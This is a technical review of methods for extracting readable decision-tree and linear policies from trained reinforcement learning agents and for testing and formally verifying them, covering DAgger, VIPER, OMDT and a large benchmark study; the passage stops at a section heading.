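# Extracting and testing the policies of trained reinforcement learning agents in a common setting

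## What a learned policy is, and what it means to extract or test one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. At the end of training the agent has a policy, which is a rule that takes whatever the agent observes and gives an action or a probability for each action. A neural network usually stores this rule as a large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what the rule is by reading the weights.

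Policy extraction produces a simpler, readable policy, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the trained one. Policy testing searches for situations in which the trained policy fails. Researchers in both areas have mostly used their own agents, environments and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) listed benchmarks for standardised comparison among the work the field still had to do.

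### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

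The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* is a convenient small example, in which a simulated craft has to land on a pad. Its state is eight numbers: two coordinates, two velocities, the angle, the speed of rotation, and a yes-or-no value for each leg's contact with the ground. The four actions are to do nothing or to fire the left, main or right engine. The reward at each step rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and becomes more upright. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3, and each frame of side-engine fire subtracts 0.03. A crash subtracts 100 points and a safe landing adds 100. An episode counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points.

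The return is the total reward collected in an episode. Since the start and sometimes the environment are random, people usually report its average over many episodes. Two related quantities look forward from a single moment. The value of a state is the return expected from that state onwards if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value also fixes the next action:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} \,\Big|\, s_t=s\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} \,\Big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big].$$

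Here $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $r$ is the reward, with the discount left out. If the lander is low and falling fast, firing the main engine might have a Q-value of 150 and doing nothing might have one of −60 (both numbers are invented). High above the pad, the Q-values of the same two actions might differ by a point or two, because the agent has time to make up for a poor choice.

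Very different policies can earn the same average return. Suppose one lander scores 230 in every episode, while another scores 255 in nine episodes out of ten and crashes in the tenth with a score of 5. Both average 230. Even two landers with identical scores in every episode could land differently, one by braking early and drifting in, the other by burning hard late. Bewley (2020) argues in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* that many policies can reach the same overall performance while choosing quite different actions and passing through different states. The average also covers only the conditions in which it was measured. Wind is off by default in Lunar Lander, so a score of 230 under default settings doesn't show how well a lander handles wind.

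### Extraction and testing

Policy extraction starts from the trained policy under study, here called the source policy. The researcher picks a policy class, a family of readable rules such as decision trees of limited depth, linear maps or logical rules, then looks for the member that best imitates the source policy. This is the extracted policy. For the lander, it might be a tree with a dozen branches, one of which fires the main engine if the height is below 0.3 and the vertical velocity is below −0.2.

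Researchers were already extracting rules from neural networks at the end of the 1980s, before deep reinforcement learning, mostly from networks that classify inputs. Some methods derived rules from the network's individual units, while others used only its inputs and outputs. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, used the second approach in an algorithm called Trepan, which queries a network and builds a decision tree from the answers. One of his test domains was an elevator controller that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, so the extraction of trees from learned policies dates back about thirty years. Most of the later methods that convert a policy to a readable format also need only the source policy's actions. Milani and colleagues describe the task as a classification problem in which the state is the input and the source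 policy's action is the label. They also caution that the readable version is only an approximation of the source policy, which is true of all these methods.

Policy testing runs the source policy without changing it. A test case is an initial state or environment configuration in which the tester checks whether the policy fails. For the lander, a test case could be a hard initial push, gravity at −12 (the default is −10), or wind at a power of 20. The tester also needs a test oracle, a criterion for deciding whether a run counts as a failure. "The craft crashed" and "the return was below 200" are both sensible oracles for Lunar Lander, but a craft that burns a lot of fuel and settles gently far from the pad could pass the first and fail the second. Testing tools differ in what they vary and how they search, but they all look for bad runs that an average would obscure. A failed run proves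 that the policy can fail in that test case, but it doesn't show which part of the policy is responsible. A readable copy could help identify that part, provided it matches the policy in the states where the failure occurred.

The phrase "policy extraction" has a second, unrelated meaning in the literature. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, an algorithm often first learns a value function (estimates of how good states and actions are) and then derives a policy from it. This second step is also called policy extraction. *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) uses the term this way. Its extractor trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions and gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage, up to a cap. The method resembles the imitation described below, but there is no already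 trained policy to copy, and the result need not be readable. From here on, extraction means only producing a readable copy of a trained policy.

### Copying by imitation, and why errors compound

The obvious way to make the copy is behaviour cloning. One runs the source policy for many episodes, records each state together with the action taken in it, and fits the copy to those pairs as one would fit any classifier. For a source policy $\pi^{*}$ and a policy class $\Pi$, simple cloning picks

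$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s_i)\neq\pi^{*}(s_i)\},$$

that is, the member of the class with the fewest disagreements over the $N$ recorded states.

But those states come from the source's own runs. A good lander almost never tilts by 40 degrees near the ground, so the records contain almost nothing about what to do there. If the copy makes a small mistake and tilts a little more than the source would have, it enters a state with fewer examples behind it, where it is more likely to be wrong again. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the standard term, covariate shift, for this difference between the distribution of states used to train the copy and the distribution it encounters in use.

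Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. If the copy disagrees with the source at an average rate of $\epsilon$ on the states that the source visits, then

$$J(\hat{\pi})\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\epsilon.$$

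The bound contains the square of $T$ because the copy has $T$ chances to make a mistake, each with an average probability of $\epsilon$, and one mistake can add cost at up to $T$ steps. In an invented example, if an episode had 400 steps and the copy disagreed with the source on one in a thousand of the source's own states, it would differ an average of 0.4 times per episode on those states, yet the bound would allow an extra cost of 160 out of a possible 400. This is a worst case, but in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$.

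Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Run the source policy, record states and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Run the copy and record the states that it reaches.
3. Query the source policy for the action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and fit a new copy to the whole.
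5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the copy that does best on validation.

If the copy drifts into a steep tilt, the next dataset contains steep tilts labelled with the source's actions. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action when the source takes over immediately afterwards. Then a copy with error rate $\epsilon$ on its *own* states satisfies $J(\hat{\pi})\le J(\pi^{*})+uT\epsilon$, and after enough rounds DAgger finds a copy that comes within a constant of such a bound. With $u=5$ and the numbers above, the extra cost is at most 2 instead of 160. This advantage over cloning depends on $u$ being small, which means that the source can recover from the copy's mistakes. It can do so high above the pad, but just above the ground one wrong burn may decide the episode. If $u$ grows in proportion to $T$, the advantage disappears.

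The experiments fit the theory well. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart from a human driver's demonstrations, on a track that floats in space. Plain cloning did not improve with more data, because the good laps were much alike and did not show how to get back to the middle of the road. With DAgger, using one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle, a position the demonstrations did not cover, while the policies trained with DAgger learned to get him free.

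Neither demonstrator was a network trained by reinforcement learning, but such a network suits DAgger better than a human driver, who gets tired of labelling states. A stored policy can be queried as many times as needed.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that cloning a policy causes a smaller shortfall in reward than people had thought. They prove that the shortfall need grow only linearly with episode length if cloning uses a logarithmic loss instead of counting disagreements, and if the source policy is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step. They also cloned agents trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking task and an Atari game. With rewards scaled to remove the effect of length, the shortfall did not get worse in longer episodes. However, their main analysis assumes that the policy class contains the source policy.

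Extraction deliberately breaks that assumption, since nobody expects a tree with a dozen branches to match a neural network exactly. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting loss misspecification error and notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce it. According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), theoretical work from 2025 shows that error amplification returns in exactly this situation. The older warning about cloning therefore still seems right for readable copies. DAgger moves a small tree's errors to places where they do less harm, but the tree is still too small to be right everywhere.

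### Fidelity depends on where one measures it

Fidelity is how often the extracted policy chooses the same action as the source policy. The definition is incomplete until one names a state distribution $d$, which describes how often each state comes up when a given policy acts in a given environment:

$$F_{d}(\hat{\pi},\pi^{*})=\Pr_{s\sim d}\big[\hat{\pi}(s)=\pi^{*}(s)\big].$$

If the policies give probabilities instead of single actions, one also has to decide when they count as choosing the same action, for example when their most probable actions match.

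The numbers in the following table are invented. They describe one source policy and one copy of it for Lunar Lander, with all states sorted into three kinds.

| Kind of state | Copy and source agree | Share of the source's states | Share of the copy's states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High above the pad | 99% | 80% | 60% |
| Near the pad, upright | 95% | 18% | 20% |
| Near the pad, badly tilted | 40% | 2% | 20% |
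| **Fidelity** | | **97.1%** | **86.4%** |

Within each kind of state, the copy agrees with the source at the same rate in both of the last two columns. The overall figures differ because the copy spends ten times as large a share of its steps in the tilted states, where it copies the source poorly. A test set with equal numbers of all three kinds of state would give a third figure, 78%. Readers therefore need to know the distribution of states behind a figure such as "97% fidelity".

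Bewley likewise distinguishes between measuring fidelity on the source's states, on the copy's states, or on states chosen because they matter for some question. Even a correct fidelity figure on the source's states can be a misleading guide to performance. In his own experiment with decision trees fitted to car-driving policies, the largest trees matched unseen test data at least 99.9% of the time, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A plain count of agreements treats every state alike, regardless of how serious a mistake there would be. One remedy, used by the VIPER algorithm, is to weight states by their Q-values.

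### Four criteria and two purposes

Fidelity was one of four criteria that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed for judging extracted rules. They wrote about networks in general, and their list became the usual yardstick. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives working definitions:

- **Fidelity:** the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer.
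- **Accuracy:** the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly.
- **Consistency:** whether rules extracted in different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way.
- **Comprehensibility:** the number of rules, and the number of conditions in each.

The last is the crudest. Counting conditions is easy, but the count doesn't show whether a person can work through the rules by hand (called simulatability in later work).

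Zhou was concerned that the first two criteria, fidelity and accuracy, conflict. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the rules can repeat it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. For example, if a network is right on 90 of 100 examples, rules that are right on all 100 must disagree with it on 10. He concluded that people were using one name for two goals, and that those who want an accurate, readable system should drop fidelity, while those who want to understand the network should drop accuracy. He thought the second group should even be suspicious of rules that do better than the network, since such rules cannot reflect how it works.

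Bewley extends this to agents, where it is harder to apply because no action in a Markov decision process is "correct" in the way a class label is. Expected return therefore has to stand in for accuracy. He then separates two projects. The first is to build a readable replacement for the agent, using the source policy as a teacher that one can discard afterwards. The measure of success is the return that the replacement earns. The second is to describe an agent that one means to keep using. The measure is then some form of fidelity, so a copy that lands more safely than its source is a poor description of it.

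He even holds that nobody working on the second project should run the copy as a controller. That seems too strict. If a copy crashes where its source lands, it may be wrong in states that the source visits only rarely, which would make it a flawed description. Or it may have reached states that the source never visits, in which case it may still describe the source well. We can tell which by running the copy and measuring fidelity separately on the source's states and on the copy's states, with rare states reported on their own.

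## Extracting a decision tree from a neural network: VIPER

A small tree cannot match a network in every state, so it matters where the tree makes its mistakes. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this with an algorithm called VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction). VIPER builds on DAgger and adds information about how much each mistake would reduce the agent's future reward.

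"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" focuses more on proving properties of a policy than on reading it. Software can check whether a decision tree ever does something dangerous much faster than it can check a neural network. The paper extracts a tree, proves properties of it, and proposes running it in place of the network. In Bewley's terms, this is building a replacement, and return is the natural measure of success.

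### The algorithm

VIPER needs a source policy, the source's Q-values, and an environment in which to run episodes. It also needs a state made of meaningful quantities, because each branch of the tree compares one quantity with a threshold. It works like this:

1. Collect states as DAgger does: run the latest tree (in the first round, the source), label each state with the source's action, and add the results to the pool from earlier rounds.
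2. Give each state the weight $w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, using the source's values. This is the gap between following the source and taking the worst available action once.
3. Draw a new training set from the pool, with each state's chance of selection proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the new set with CART, a standard algorithm that picks the feature and threshold that best separate the labels, splits the data there, and repeats the process in each half.
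5. Return to step 1. After the last round, keep the tree that did best on validation.

The weighting and resampling are VIPER's additions, and they leave CART itself unchanged.

### What the weights have to do with return

The weight comes from a loss function. Suppose the copy $\pi$ chooses one action in state $s$ and the source $\pi^*$ takes over immediately afterwards. The return lost through that one choice is

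$$\ell(s,\pi)=V^{\pi^*}(s)-Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi(s)).$$

Let $\ell(\pi)$ be the average of this loss over the $T$ steps of an episode, in the states that the copy itself visits. Bastani and his co-authors prove that, for any policy at all,

$$T\,\ell(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\pi^*),$$

where $J$ is again expected total cost, here simply the negative of the return. The proof is short. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, so the loss at each step is the value of the present state, minus the reward, minus the expected value of the next state. Added up over an episode, all the values cancel except the first. What remains is the return the source would have earned from the start, minus the return the copy did earn.

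A count of disagreements has no such link to return. The paper illustrates this with a corridor in which the agent starts in the middle. The source walks left and steps down through an exit worth $T$. The right-hand end is worth $T-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the source only in the state with the exit, so it misses the exit and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns $T-\alpha$. Fidelity therefore favours the copy that goes left, even though the other has the higher return and is favoured by the loss above.

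CART only distinguishes right labels from wrong ones, so VIPER replaces the loss with an upper bound:

$$\ell(s,\pi)\le w(s)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s)\neq\pi^*(s)\}.$$

The bound treats every wrong action as if it were the worst one. This is exact when there are only two actions and the source takes the better one, but with three or more, the bound can greatly overestimate how bad a wrong action is.

The general version of the method, Q-DAgger, comes with a guarantee. If the weighted loss is convex in the copy's parameters, then after enough rounds one of the copies satisfies, with high probability,

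$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T\varepsilon_N+\tilde O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average weighted loss that any single member of the policy class achieves on the states from all $N$ rounds. DAgger's bound has $uT\epsilon$ in the same place, so every mistake counts as much as the worst one, $u$. Q-DAgger gives a large weight only to mistakes in states where the choice of action matters a lot, such as when a pole balanced on a cart is about to fall. A copy that is right in those few critical states still has a good bound under Q-DAgger, however long the episode.

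This guarantee doesn't apply to VIPER. A tree consists of discrete choices of features and thresholds, so its loss is not convex, and no known online learning algorithm has the property that DAgger's proof requires in that case. Refitting the tree to all the data in each round is a heuristic. The lemma still holds, because it covers every policy, so it gives exactly the reward lost through a tree's mistakes. But there is no guarantee that VIPER will find a tree for which this loss is small.

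### Two states

In an invented example, the lunar lander has two kinds of state, each with two actions. High above the pad, the Q-values are 10 and 9.8, so the weight is $10-9.8=0.2$. Just above the ground, they are 10 and −50, so the weight is $10-(-50)=60$. A state near the ground is therefore 300 times as likely to enter the training set as one high up.

Now suppose that an episode has 400 steps and that, whatever the tree does, 99% of the recorded states are high up and 1% are near the ground.

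| Kind of state | Share of pool | Weight | Share after resampling | Return lost per episode if the tree is always wrong there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High above the pad | 99% | 0.2 | 25% | 79 |
| Just above the ground | 1% | 60 | 75% | 240 |

If the tree is too small to get both kinds of state right, it should make its errors high above the pad. That tree would lose 79 points with a fidelity of 1%, while a tree with the opposite errors would lose 240 points with a fidelity of 99%. Without the weights, CART would choose the tree with the higher fidelity.

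### When the source has no Q-values

Many agents learn a policy directly, without a Q-function. For these, VIPER sets $Q(s,a)=\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that the source gives each action. The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, whose objective adds a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices to the usual reward. The best policy under that objective chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so the log-probabilities of two actions in the same state differ by exactly as much as their Q-values.

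With two actions, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A source that splits 55 to 45 gives a weight of 0.2, and one that splits 99.9 to 0.1 gives 6.9. This works well if the source strongly favors one action only in states where the choice matters a lot. Training a network for reward alone gives little reason to expect this. The network may put nearly all its probability on one of two equally good actions, and VIPER would then treat a harmless state as a critical one. Weights from a real Q-function seem preferable wherever one exists.

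### The results of 2018

The original experiments were small even for their time. Each tree in the following table imitates a neural network, except the one in the fourth row.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's return | Source's return | Property checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small changes of state leave the action unchanged |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The player never loses |
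| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up |
| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 | 200 | not given | The system settles at the upright position |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated runner) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

The returns of 21, 250 and 200 are the maximum for their tasks. For Atari Pong, the source network worked from screen images, while the tree received a short list of numbers such as the ball's position and velocity. Bastani and colleagues also extracted Pong trees with plain DAgger, and without VIPER's weighting the trees were much larger. To reach a return of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. To reach the maximum of 21, VIPER needed 769 and DAgger needed 7,967.

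The larger trees are still unreadable, because nobody can work through 769 nodes by hand, let alone 9,757. The three-node tree for cart-pole is a single comparison with an action on each side, and it mostly shows how easy cart-pole is.

More recent comparisons are less favorable. *DiPRL* (2026), which proposes a way to train readable programs directly, includes VIPER as a baseline. VIPER matched its source on cart-pole again, but on Lunar Lander its tree scored 164 against the source's 283, too low to count as a solution. On DoorKey, where an agent must find a key and open a door, it scored 0.55 against 0.97. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distilled networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and matched the sources on most tasks, but not on half-cheetah or a simulated walker. The paper suggests that the limit on leaves is probably the reason. That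 fits the 2018 result, since a binary tree with 9,757 nodes has 4,879 leaves.

Oddly, the pruning paper's Lunar Lander tree did much better than the policy it was extracted from. The two papers used different source policies and fitted their trees differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but they also don't show whether trees are a good policy class for Lunar Lander.

### How to check a tree formally

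A tree that compares one quantity at a time with a threshold divides the state space into boxes and takes the same action everywhere inside a box. If the environment's dynamics are linear within regions, the tree and the environment together can be described by a finite list of cases, each giving the next state as a linear function of the current state within one region.

To check a property, one writes out the list for every time step, then adds the condition that the run starts in a permitted state and the negation of the property. A solver then searches for numbers that satisfy all of these constraints. Any solution describes a run that breaks the property. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the property holds for every permitted starting state, even though there are infinitely many.

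Toy Pong is the best example of the method. A ball bounces off three walls, and a paddle guards the bottom of the screen. The ball starts in the upper half of a screen 20 units high, with a vertical speed of at least 1. To show that the paddle never misses, it is enough to prove that the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, because it is then in a permitted starting state again and the same argument applies indefinitely.

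The solver, Z3, found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Ordinary evaluation had missed this failure, with the tree averaging a perfect 250 over 50 episodes. The researchers tried adding a branch at the top of the tree with a safer action for that region and, separately, making the paddle one unit longer. Z3 proved that with either repair the player never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

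The other proofs have more conditions. For the moving cart-pole, the proof covers only the first ten of 200 steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For the stationary cart-pole, neither the network nor its tree was stable, despite their perfect returns, because the reward only required that the pole not fall. The stable tree in the table instead imitates a controller from classical control theory.

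Robustness is easier to check because it doesn't involve the environment's motion. For a given state, one computes the smallest change that would lead to each leaf with a different action. Any change smaller than the least of these leaves the action the same. For the Pong tree, this took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states on a comparable network and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

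A proof about the extracted tree is not a proof about the original network. In toy Pong, the tree failed on a counterexample that the network handled, and the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network failed elsewhere. This gap matters only to people who use the network instead of the tree.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to bridge this gap. They trained simulated drones to capture targets on a grid while exchanging messages, then fitted a tree to each drone's network with plain CART. They computed the probabilities of events with PRISM, a program for checking systems with random behavior. For five drones, the trees matched the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases, and 16 of 18 properties held, including a 1% limit on the probability of collision, which was 0.3%.

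They also derived a worst-case bound for carrying such a result over from the trees to the networks. The probability of a bad event can rise by at most the number of steps times the rate of disagreement between tree and network. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the bound is 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. So they ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%. The trees and networks matched less closely on capturing all the targets, at 43.8% and 48.2% respectively. The collision rate is reassuring, but this evidence comes from simulating the networks directly and doesn't depend on the trees.

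### How good are the trees for their size?

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, compared VIPER's trees with the best possible trees of a given size. Their method, OMDT, uses no source policy and instead chooses every threshold and every leaf's action together, in one large optimisation problem that maximises expected discounted return. A solver gradually improves the tree and lowers an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. When the tree's return equals the bound, the tree is provably optimal.

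They limited the trees to depth 3, which allows at most seven branches and eight leaves, and tried 13 small problems. VIPER had an optimal source with exact Q-values, so a bad source can't explain its failures. The selected scores below are scaled so that random actions score 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1.

| Problem | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
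| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen Lake, 12×12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT did better than VIPER on eight of the 13 environments, tied on three and did worse on two. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. On the largest map, the optimal source often passes through the right-hand side, but its route is too intricate for a small tree to follow. VIPER still used leaves on the right-hand side, which its tree never reached, and had too few remaining to avoid the holes on the left. This can happen because VIPER keeps the states from the source's own runs in its pool of data to the end.

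The XOR result probably has a different cause. Greedy learners like CART are known to struggle with XOR because no single split helps until a second one follows it. A better tree-fitting algorithm might fix this without any change to the imitation procedure.

OMDT can't replace VIPER on larger problems. It needs the complete table of transition probabilities, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator, and OMDT's running time can grow exponentially. Two hours was too short for tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, and the solver proved optimality on only seven of the 13 problems. OMDT is useful as a benchmark, and comparisons with it show that VIPER's small trees are often far from the best available.

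### Sources that no tree approximates well

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that the problem starts with extracting the tree from a network that was trained without regard to what a tree can express. If no small tree approximates the network well, the extracted tree will perform poorly, even when a quite different small tree would have performed well.

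Their alternative makes the agent build the tree as it learns. They add new actions to the environment, each of which tests whether some feature of the state is above some value. The agent sees only the bounds that its tests have established so far, and each test carries a small penalty. The bounds reset when the agent takes one of the original actions. A neural network can learn this extended task, but it behaves exactly like a decision tree, with the tests as branches and the original actions as leaves, so there is no later approximation step.

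PotholeWorld is a test problem designed to show the difference. The agent travels 50 units along a three-lane road. Lane one gives 10% less reward per unit. Lanes two and three give the full reward but contain potholes, and the agent loses 5 points for each one it hits. The potholes are at least one unit apart and no step is longer than one unit, so either lane two or lane three is always clear. A perfect source therefore never uses lane one. A small tree can't store the positions of all the potholes, so it should use lane one most of the time.

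VIPER can't learn this, because lane one never appears among the labels. Consider a leaf that covers equal numbers of states with a pothole ahead in lane two and in lane three. Either label loses 5 points half the time, or 2.5 on average, while lane one would lose about 0.08. The Q-values contain that information, but VIPER keeps only the gap to the worst action. The upper bound described earlier does the most harm in cases like this.

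With no tight limit on depth, VIPER averaged about 46.3 points on this problem, barely more than the roughly 45 an agent can earn without leaving lane one. The best variant of the new method averaged 49.2, though another averaged only 45.4. Under strict depth limits, the new method consistently did better than VIPER. In a second problem, which involved making items in the right order, both methods earned the same return, but VIPER's trees were about six levels deep and the new method's about four, because VIPER had copied complications that the task didn't require.

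Neither criticism contradicts the lemma. A tree that minimised the exact loss on its own states would be the best possible tree. VIPER instead uses a greedy algorithm to minimise an upper bound on that loss, on states that come partly from other policies. Each of these three differences can lower the tree's return.

How much the criticism matters depends on whether the tree is meant to replace the source agent or to describe it, which are Bewley's two projects. For a replacement, it is fair to say that one should optimise the tree directly. But a directly optimised tree doesn't describe any existing agent. If it sensibly kept to lane one, for example, it would misdescribe a source agent that never goes there.

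### Using the value of every action

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, object to something else: VIPER has to keep querying the source. Their algorithm, EXPLAIN, works from a fixed set of recorded episodes that include the source's Q-values. It produces a linear policy, in which each action gets a weighted sum of the state's features and the sums determine the probabilities. In essence it maximises

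$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\;-\;\eta\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi^*(a\mid s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the advantage of an action and $\eta$ sets how much plain imitation counts.

The advantage is VIPER's exact loss with the sign reversed, so EXPLAIN uses the value of every action and could learn that a second-best action is almost as good as the source's choice. However, all the states come from the source's own runs, so covariate shift returns. The objection about querying matters only when only logs remain or nobody can run the environment again.

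The experiments are modest. On a pendulum task with 100 actions, many of them equivalent by design, the advantage term raised the average return and reduced its variation compared with imitation alone. On a version of Mountain Car, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, imitation alone was enough. In the most interesting case, the source was a trading agent built from a large ensemble of trees, and its linear copy reduced to one rule: buy if the best bid is for a larger quantity than the best offer, and sell short if it is smaller. In a simulation without transaction costs, the copy's profits were satisfactory compared with the source's. A trader can judge such a rule at a glance, unlike a tree with 769 nodes.

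### Several agents at once

When agents have to cooperate, a mistake by one may matter only because of what another does. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to this setting in two ways. The simpler version, IVIPER, extracts one tree at a time while all the other agents keep their networks. Each tree therefore learns to work with networks that will themselves be replaced by trees.

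MAVIPER extracts the agents' trees together. It weights a state by how much an agent could lose through its worst action, averaged over what its teammates might do. It grows the trees one level at a time, taking each tree in turn, and predicts what each finished tree would do. It drops a recorded state from the data if too few of the agents would act correctly there, because one agent's correct action is of little use when its partners get theirs wrong.

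The tests used three simple simulated worlds and trees of depth 6 or less. In one world, two defenders have to cover two targets so that an opponent can't tell which is the real one. With trees of depth 4 and a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded 33% of the time and MAVIPER's 77%. The trees suggest that MAVIPER did better because each of its defenders mostly used the position of a different target, while both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real one, which also revealed it to the opponent.

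That advantage may be less reliable than it looked. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) presents a faster successor, HYDRAVIPER, and compares it with MAVIPER and IVIPER on the same defence task. Neither MAVIPER nor HYDRAVIPER did substantially better than IVIPER, which the paper attributes to the high degree of chance in the environment. HYDRAVIPER came close to MAVIPER's performance in about a tenth of the training time. In simulated traffic-signal control, HYDRAVIPER performed best of the three and took less than half as long as either of the others. On one road network, its trees substantially outperformed the neural networks they had copied.

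## Forty thousand extracted policies under one protocol

Separate studies, like the two that extracted trees for Lunar Lander, are hard to compare. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* by extracting about 40,000 policies under one protocol. They took source policies from a public collection, copied them into 15 kinds of simpler policy, and scored the copies on common scales of return and readability.

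The researchers mainly wanted to measure readability without human readers, because studies with people are slow and expensive. Some earlier papers call a policy interpretable simply because it is a tree. Others, including those by Bastani and Topin, count nodes, although finding a single action means following only one path through the tree. Papers that compare different kinds of policy have often used different software for each kind. Bastani and colleagues checked a tree's robustness in seconds and a network's in minutes, but they used a different tool for the network, so part of the gap may come from the tools.

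### Sources, copies and tasks

RL Baselines3 Zoo, a training framework for Stable Baselines3, includes tuned settings for common environments and agents trained with those settings. Kohler and colleagues used these agents as their source policies instead of training their own, so another team can download the same networks and repeat the extraction.

The agents were trained with three standard algorithms. PPO adjusts a policy directly, DQN learns Q-values for a limited set of actions, and SAC handles continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints.

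All the copies came from a single imitation procedure, which divided a budget of 50,000 or 100,000 states evenly between rounds. The procedure is behaviour cloning if there is one round and DAgger if there are several. Adding VIPER's weights turns it into Q-DAgger, which needs a source with Q-values and discrete actions, so it ran only with DQN agents.

The copies belonged to four policy classes:

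| Policy class | How it chooses an action | Configurations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map | One weighted sum of the state per action, and the largest wins | 1 |
| Decision tree | Compares one quantity at a time with a threshold | 5, from 4 to 128 nodes |
| Oblique decision tree | Compares a combination of quantities with a threshold | 5, from 4 to 128 nodes |
| Small neural network | Several layers of weighted sums | 4, from 2×2 to 16×16 |

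Oblique trees matter most for games. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, introduced INTERPRETER, an extraction method built around oblique trees. These trees can test the difference between two quantities, such as a player's present and previous positions, which amounts to testing speed. On Atari games, oblique trees often matched the return of the policies they were extracted from, while ordinary trees never came close, even with many nodes.

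The 2025 study covered 16 tasks in three groups:

| Group | Tasks | Training algorithms of the sources | Extracted policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic control (including Lunar Lander) | 8 | PPO, DQN | about 35,000 |
| MuJoCo (simulated robots) | 4 | SAC | about 5,000 |
| Object-centred Atari games | 4 | DQN | about 400 |

In the object-centred games, an extracted policy receives a list of objects and their positions instead of screen pixels. Nearly nine out of ten extracted policies are for classic control, the easiest group, so the total of 40,000 provides little evidence about harder tasks.

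### Rewriting every policy as a plain program

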